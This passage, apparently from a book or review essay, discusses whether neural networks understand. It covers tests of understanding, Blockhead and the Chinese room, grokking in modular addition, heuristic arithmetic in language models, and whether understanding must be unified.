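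Their proposed test has three levels. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate. What-if questions ask how things would differ in other circumstances. For a weight bouncing on a spring, one might ask how the time of each bounce changes if the spring becomes four times as stiff (it halves), or what happens if the spring breaks.

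The levels matter because a machine could answer the what-questions, and even some why-questions, from memory. Correct answers to many varied what-if questions are harder to attribute to memory. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. A machine would receive a score instead of a verdict on whether it understands.

Barman and colleagues also revise a teaching test by Mario Krenn and colleagues. In the original, a machine teaches a human student a theory, and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a machine could fail because its student is a poor learner, or pass because the machine and the student are equally wrong. They would instead test the student before and after the lessons, using different questions on the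 same material, and test the machine separately. DeepMind's study of grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had a similar design, although it was not meant to test understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann offer the strongest reply to this approach. They imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling case. The model has scored 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but the score doesn't show whether the model is right about this case. The doctor can't settle this by checking how the model did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wants to find out. They conclude that she needs to know what process produced the answer.

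These accounts also explain why exams work better for people than for language models. A person who can explain something can usually also predict it and notice when it goes wrong, so examiners can test a few abilities and infer the rest. In language models these abilities need not go together, because different mechanisms may produce them. An exam designed for people could therefore lead examiners to overestimate a model that passes or underestimate one that fails.

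Neither behavioural tests nor internal evidence is sufficient in practice. The doctor cannot trace the model's circuits for her patient's case, and researchers have worked out only a small share of the circuits in large models. Behavioural tests can cover far more cases, especially if they include many what-if questions. Internal evidence is most useful where a shortcut could produce the same answers as a sound method. The argument from hidden representations requires it, because one cannot tell from a test score alone what a network represents.

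### Lookup tables

The philosopher Ned Block devised the standard counterexample to behavioural accounts in 1981. His machine, now known as Blockhead, stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any exam that fits within that length, but most people conclude that it understands nothing because it only looks up answers.

Nobody could build such a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Defenders of behavioural tests can therefore say that any real system that passes a broad enough exam must have found regularities that let it store less. This is a good defence of the tests as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't support the claim that understanding is simply the ability to pass them, because Blockhead would have that ability.

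Freeborn's account excludes Blockhead because a complete list of answers offers no compression. For the same reason, a table of all 12,769 sums in the remainder task, which is small enough to exist, would lack systematic understanding even though it would never make a mistake. Two systems with identical answers can differ in understanding, as the two taxi drivers did on ordinary days. Their difference showed when a street closed. In the remainder task, the difference would show if someone changed 113 to another number. A person who understood the rotations would know how to adapt them, while correcting the table would take at most 12,769 new checks and no insight. The trained network's weights are fixed for 113, so it could not adapt without retraining either, which is a reason to describe its understanding as limited.

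### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980) challenges every account of understanding that a computer program could satisfy. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules for manipulating the symbols and passes back answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good. Searle argues that the person does not understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program to answer the questions would not understand it either.

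A common reply is that the whole system of person and rule book understands Chinese, even though the person does not. Freeborn's account allows this, because his "agent" can be any system that contains a suitable model. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book and work outdoors. The person would then contain the whole system but, Searle thought, would still not understand Chinese.

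Searle's thought experiment does not specify the rules, which matter a great deal on Freeborn's account. A rule book that listed answers would be another Blockhead, but one that kept track of who did what in a story, and used this to answer new questions, would contain a model. Searle would say that both are only symbols to the person inside. But this is a point about what the person understands, and someone who memorized the rules might contain a process whose results they could not interpret. The torus example suggests some caution about crediting the whole system, because if that is always allowed, people can increase a network's understanding just by attaching useful programs to it.

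*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related argument by Stevan Harnad, who compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each symbol leads only to other symbols, not to the things they stand for. This is an objection to premise 3, which concerns aboutness, and it is strongest against systems that learn from text alone. A weather network, by contrast, receives measurements of the atmosphere, and people can check its forecasts against the weather. Searle thought cameras or other sensors would not help, because they would only give the room more symbols. Someone who accepts that learning and use can give internal states their content has no reason to agree with him.

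### Narrowness, silence and consciousness

A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and discuss a medical case. Another familiar objection, that networks can do only narrow tasks and fail when circumstances differ from their training, is therefore out of date as a general claim about AI. Gary Marcus made this objection in 2020.

Beckmann and Queloz gave a more specific version of the objection. They distinguished crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle when it meets a new kind of problem. Their main test of fluid understanding was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and they reported that language models of the time usually struggled with it. They added that a procedure fixed in training can still amount to crystallized understanding. Many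 networks in science remain narrow. This limits what they could understand but does not show that they understand nothing; being able to play chess, for example, would not make Othello-GPT understand Othello any better.

Most networks also cannot state what they have supposedly understood. Freeborn replies that much human understanding is tacit. A physicist who catches a ball does not solve Newton's equations, and chess grandmasters recognize good positions by patterns they cannot fully put into words. This is a good reply if the claim is only that a network understands something. Scientific understanding usually also requires the ability to state what is understood, because scientists need to criticize and build on each other's ideas. But being able to state a principle is not sufficient for understanding, since a language model can recite the rule for adding large numbers whether or not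 it adds them that way.

The objection that understanding requires a conscious mind is harder to assess. Barman and colleagues point out that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding, because people often feel they understand things they cannot explain. This shows that the feeling is not sufficient for understanding, but consciousness might still be necessary. Tamir and Shech reply that simply insisting on a mind begs the question against machines. An account that leaves consciousness out from the start could also be said to beg the question, in favor of machines.

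People can disagree about this while agreeing on every fact about what a network represents, computes and predicts. They may mean different things by "understanding", in which case a network could have Freeborn's kind without the conscious kind. Premise 6 requires only some kind of understanding, so the objection does not refute it, but the conclusion is weaker as a result. Someone who thinks that an unconscious system can only imitate understanding will reject the premise, and more evidence about hidden representations would give them no reason to change their mind.

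## One general rule or many local fragments

Someone who has learned to add can use one method for any two numbers. A network that gives correct sums might also have one method, or it might have hundreds of tricks that each work for some numbers. Either kind of network could have accurate hidden content and use it, so both could satisfy the argument's premises about use and accuracy. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that understanding a subject means seeing how a large number of facts follow from a few principles.

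### Adding numbers on a circle

Beckmann and Queloz's example of principled understanding is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. It comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but stayed poor at the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

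The network combines rotations on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, counting up by 1 means moving k/113 of the way round, and this network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it has to add angles with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 lies at 1,400/113 turns, or 12 full turns and 140.2°. The number 50 lies at 6 full turns and 70.1°. The angles add up to 210.3°, which is the position of 37.

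The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but on this circle 45 is only 3.2° away and scores almost as well. The other circles separate the two. The table simplifies slightly by giving each circle equal weight.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
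| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the network did worse than random guessing without them.

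The rule alone is slightly better at addition than the whole network, because the network's other activity only interferes. But the network depends on the rule for every sum, which makes this such a clear case of unified content.

The sudden jump in accuracy was also misleading. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies during training. They found that it memorized sums for about 1,400 passes and then gradually built the circular method over the next 8,000, while its test accuracy hardly changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorized solution acts as noise that hampers the general one. Test accuracy jumped only after weight decay had removed most of the memorized solution.

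### Other methods for the same task

Other networks learn to add differently. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the method above the "clock" and described a second one, the "pizza", which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between points at 140.2° and 70.1° lies in the direction of 105.1°. Doubling this angle gives the same total as before, to within rounding. The method works poorly when the two points are on opposite sides of a circle, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. The network has to rely on other circles for such pairs. Changing a network's width or attention mechanism could determine which method it learned.

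Perfect answers therefore don't show that a network has found "the" rule for modular addition. Even two clock networks could use different circles, since 113 is prime and any frequency from 1 to 56 gives every number its own point. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that there is a single algorithm at a more abstract level. That may be right, but it doesn't affect whether each network has a general rule. Clock and pizza networks both do, because each uses one set of steps for every sum.

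A single general rule can also be hard to recognize. Researchers studying networks that multiply modulo a prime found that the networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, and concluded that their method was different and less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent shows that only a few frequencies matter and that the network is again adding on circles.

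### Arithmetic in language models

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else. In a study published in 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues analysed how several of these models do simple arithmetic. Freeborn reports that the models used what the study calls a bag of heuristics, rather than memorized answers or general rules. Many of these heuristics apply only when the numbers fall within a certain range.

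For example, one group of units might boost every answer from 125 to 139 when the sum is roughly that large, and another might boost every answer that ends in 2. For 47 + 85, both groups would be active, and 132 is the only answer that both would boost. Each heuristic captures something true about numbers, and together they may give the right answer to every sum in the range they cover, but that does not guarantee right answers for larger numbers. The study tested only numbers that the models could process as a single symbol, so it does not show how the models handle longer ones.

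Also in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. The researchers also found that the part for last digits 6 and 9 was active in quite different contexts, such as when the model had to calculate the year a journal volume appeared. This makes the model look less fragmented, because although it has no single method for addition, it reuses one of its partial methods in other tasks where it applies.

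Both studies describe models from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are much better at mathematics, but better answers alone cannot show whether they also add in a more unified way, which remains an open question. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3, a 2020 model. It correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, perhaps because it had acquired one procedure for counting anything, or perhaps because its training had covered animals better.

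Othello-GPT complicates the choice between one general rule and many local fragments. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found the network updates its representation of the board with many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A person would use the same rule for every line on the board. Yet the network's predictions draw on a single representation of the board, so the content is unified even though many separate rules produce it.

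### Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn thinks that patchworks like these are typical. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often have real understanding, but it usually falls short of a scientific ideal. Ideally, scientists derive a phenomenon from something more basic, express the derivation in symbols that others can inspect and criticize, and use the same few principles for many phenomena. Freeborn argues that networks seldom derive phenomena from something more basic, that their internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the target system, and that their abilities come from many locally reliable pieces with few general principles to unite them.

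If he is right, a small change that makes no real difference to the target system can move an input from one piece to another and change the answer. This would help explain why a neural network can succeed at tasks people find difficult and fail at ones they find easy.

He gives three reasons to expect patchworks. Large networks have enough capacity for them, since an architecture that finds patterns in real data can also memorize random labels. Training often reaches them early because it improves the weights in small steps, and any local trick that lowers the error is an improvement. Once a patchwork gives good enough answers, the training objective provides little pressure to replace it.

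The last reason is the most convincing because modular addition offers a test of it. Once the network had memorized its training sums, its error on them was tiny, but weight decay still favoured smaller weights, and the circular method needed smaller weights than memorization did. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization. Other networks have grokked without regularization, but it can take much longer.

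Freeborn also connects the patchwork to the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's function. This is less convincing, because the network that adds on circles also uses ReLUs, and it builds approximate cosines out of flat pieces while still following one rule. The number of pieces in a function is a poor guide to how many principles are needed to describe it.

His evidence comes from small networks, and he leaves the application to language models for later work. In two of his four examples, modular addition and Othello, the network learned something fairly general. These examples show that a network can learn a unified rule under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions hold in large models.

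### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues propose a similar idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent factors stay separate.

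Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting a hidden unit's output at every pixel shows what that unit computes, so every hidden unit in the network can be inspected this way.

One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures over generations by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues gave an equivalent network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

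The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and some later units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

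The trained network might be orderly in other coordinates, as the multiplication networks were, but recombining its units did not reveal a simpler structure. Moving its weights in random directions also still distorted the skull. This second test addresses the concern better because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates for the hidden units.

The comparison clearly shows that identical behaviour can come from very different representations. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the networks' histories differ in many ways. The evolved network started small and grew. Its ancestors were symmetric before any of them looked like a skull, and Kumar and colleagues think this order was important. The visitors also chose pictures they found interesting, which would favour networks whose small changes produce meaningful variations. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the difference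 to gradient descent alone, and they cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target picture also produced bloated networks.

A single skull is also an unusual training set. A network trained on millions of faces would have many more chances to benefit from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might produce unified representations in this way, but they worry about subjects at the frontier of knowledge, where data will always be scarce. For large models, they offer suggestive examples like GPT-3's chickens and findings by other researchers, and present their paper as the start of a discussion.

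### Experiments on the effects of unity

If unified representations are better, they should make a difference to what a network can do next. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on a function simple enough to build by hand:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If a later weight k multiplies this whole sum, changing k changes the slope equally on both sides of zero. A network that fits each side with separate units has no such weight, so learning a new slope for positive numbers may leave its output for negative numbers unchanged or make it less accurate.

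Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on positive numbers only, first towards a slope of 0.25 and then back to 1. After 20 rounds, they measured the error for negative numbers. Their hand-built, unified networks remained much more accurate than ordinary trained ones, as long as the slope changed in small steps. But the unified networks lost this advantage when retrained towards a sawtooth pattern. Unity helps with changes that preserve the regularity a network represents, but it doesn't provide a general ability to learn without forgetting.

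They found a similar advantage for the evolved Picbreeder networks. When they added spare units, retraining damaged the pictures more. This fits Freeborn's point that extra capacity makes patchworks easier to form, though the evidence comes from networks that each draw only one picture.

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly representations if designers add a training objective that favors them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and added a penalty whenever a small autoencoder could not easily compress its hidden representations. With weight decay and the fastest version of the penalty, the network reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems about 12 times sooner than with weight decay alone, comparing the medians of eight runs. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, so part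 of the benefit may come simply from squeezing the network's activity into fewer dimensions. Sheppard and colleagues also trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, and there the penalty made the hidden units more regular in only some runs.

None of these experiments involved a large language model, so there is little direct evidence on whether either hypothesis holds at that scale.

### Whether understanding has to be unified

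Philip Kitcher's account of explanation gives the main philosophical reason to value unity. He held that science advances understanding by using the same patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena, which leaves fewer facts we have to accept without explanation. Newton's laws, for example, cover both cannonballs and planets.

In 2022, Yunus Prasetya argued that neural networks do badly by this standard because each one requires its own enormously complex derivation. Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet replied that a derivation can explain something even if it is less unifying than Newton's. This dispute about explanation also applies to understanding if understanding consists in grasping explanations.

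Beisbart discusses weather forecasting in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* One can describe every network's prediction with the same pattern of argument: the inputs have these values, the outputs depend on them as this function says, and so the outputs have those values. Beisbart considers this similarity too superficial to unify anything. An explanation based on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, uses principles that also apply to completely different systems, whereas there is no reason to assume that a weather network can predict anything but weather.

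Ioannis Votsis offers a test that is easier to apply to a network's contents. He calls a hypothesis unified if evidence for one part supports the others, and "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, such as "copper conducts electricity and whales are mammals". Freeborn applies this test to modular addition. The network's correct answer to one training sum is a reason to expect a correct answer to another only after grokking, when the same circuit produces both.

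A bag of heuristics falls in between. Getting the last digit of 36 + 59 right is some evidence that a model will also get the last digit of 76 + 19 right, but not that it can estimate the size of 760 + 190. This favours Erasmus and Brunet's side of the dispute, because unity comes in degrees and most patchworks have some. Prasetya's complaint still applies to networks whose parts support each other very little.

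Freeborn's other reply is that human understanding is patchy too. If patchiness were enough to rule out understanding, people would understand very little. A physicist who is good at catching balls would probably miss them on the Moon, where the laws of motion are the same but habits learned on Earth no longer work. People also use different methods for different arithmetic problems. They remember 7 + 8, work out 467 + 385 in columns and estimate a restaurant bill.

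Kumar and colleagues note that people can deliberately reorganize their patchworks, and they see no clear counterpart to this in language models. For example, someone with two overlapping maps may suddenly realize that they show the same place and combine them without any new information. This difference is relevant to how understanding improves, but it does not show that a person with two separate maps understood nothing about either area before combining them.

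Hidden content probably doesn't have to be fully unified to support some kind of understanding, which is all that premise 6 requires. Unity matters more for premise 4, because theoretical content has to connect many observations. It also affects what a network can understand. A model that reliably combines last digits has some grasp of how last digits behave, but to credit it with understanding addition, we would need evidence that its various methods work together over a much wider range.

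### Measuring unity

Researchers could look for a general rule by testing whether different tasks share components. They could identify the units that a language model uses to add up pencils, disable them, and test the model on sums involving chickens, prices and dates. If the model has one procedure for adding, it should get worse at all of these. It should still write normal sentences, since otherwise the researchers might have damaged the model in general. A model with backup copies of the procedure could pass every test after losing one copy, so finding no decline would call for follow-up tests.

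Transfer to new tasks provides different evidence. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reuses number representations, or whole transformers, that have already grokked for other modular operations. If two operations depend on the same content, a network that starts with this content should learn the second more easily than one that starts from scratch. The comparison should also include a network that starts with content from an unrelated task, because any trained network might be a better starting point than random weights.

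The most informative test is to make one change and check many answers. In the clock network, researchers could move the hidden representation of the total by k/113 of a turn on each circle. If the network uses the rule, every answer should increase by 1, with 112 wrapping around to 0. Changing a single stored answer in a lookup table could not do this.

The change must alter the answers in the way the proposed rule predicts, as happens when changing one weight opens both sides of the evolved skull's mouth. Affecting many answers is not enough, because changing a weight in the trained skull network can disturb the whole picture, which is a sign of entanglement. Researchers could test a language model similarly by retraining it on a few prices in an invented currency with 90 cents to the dollar. If its arithmetic with money is unified, it should also carry correctly at 90 for amounts outside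 the retraining data, and still carry at 100 in ordinary dollars.
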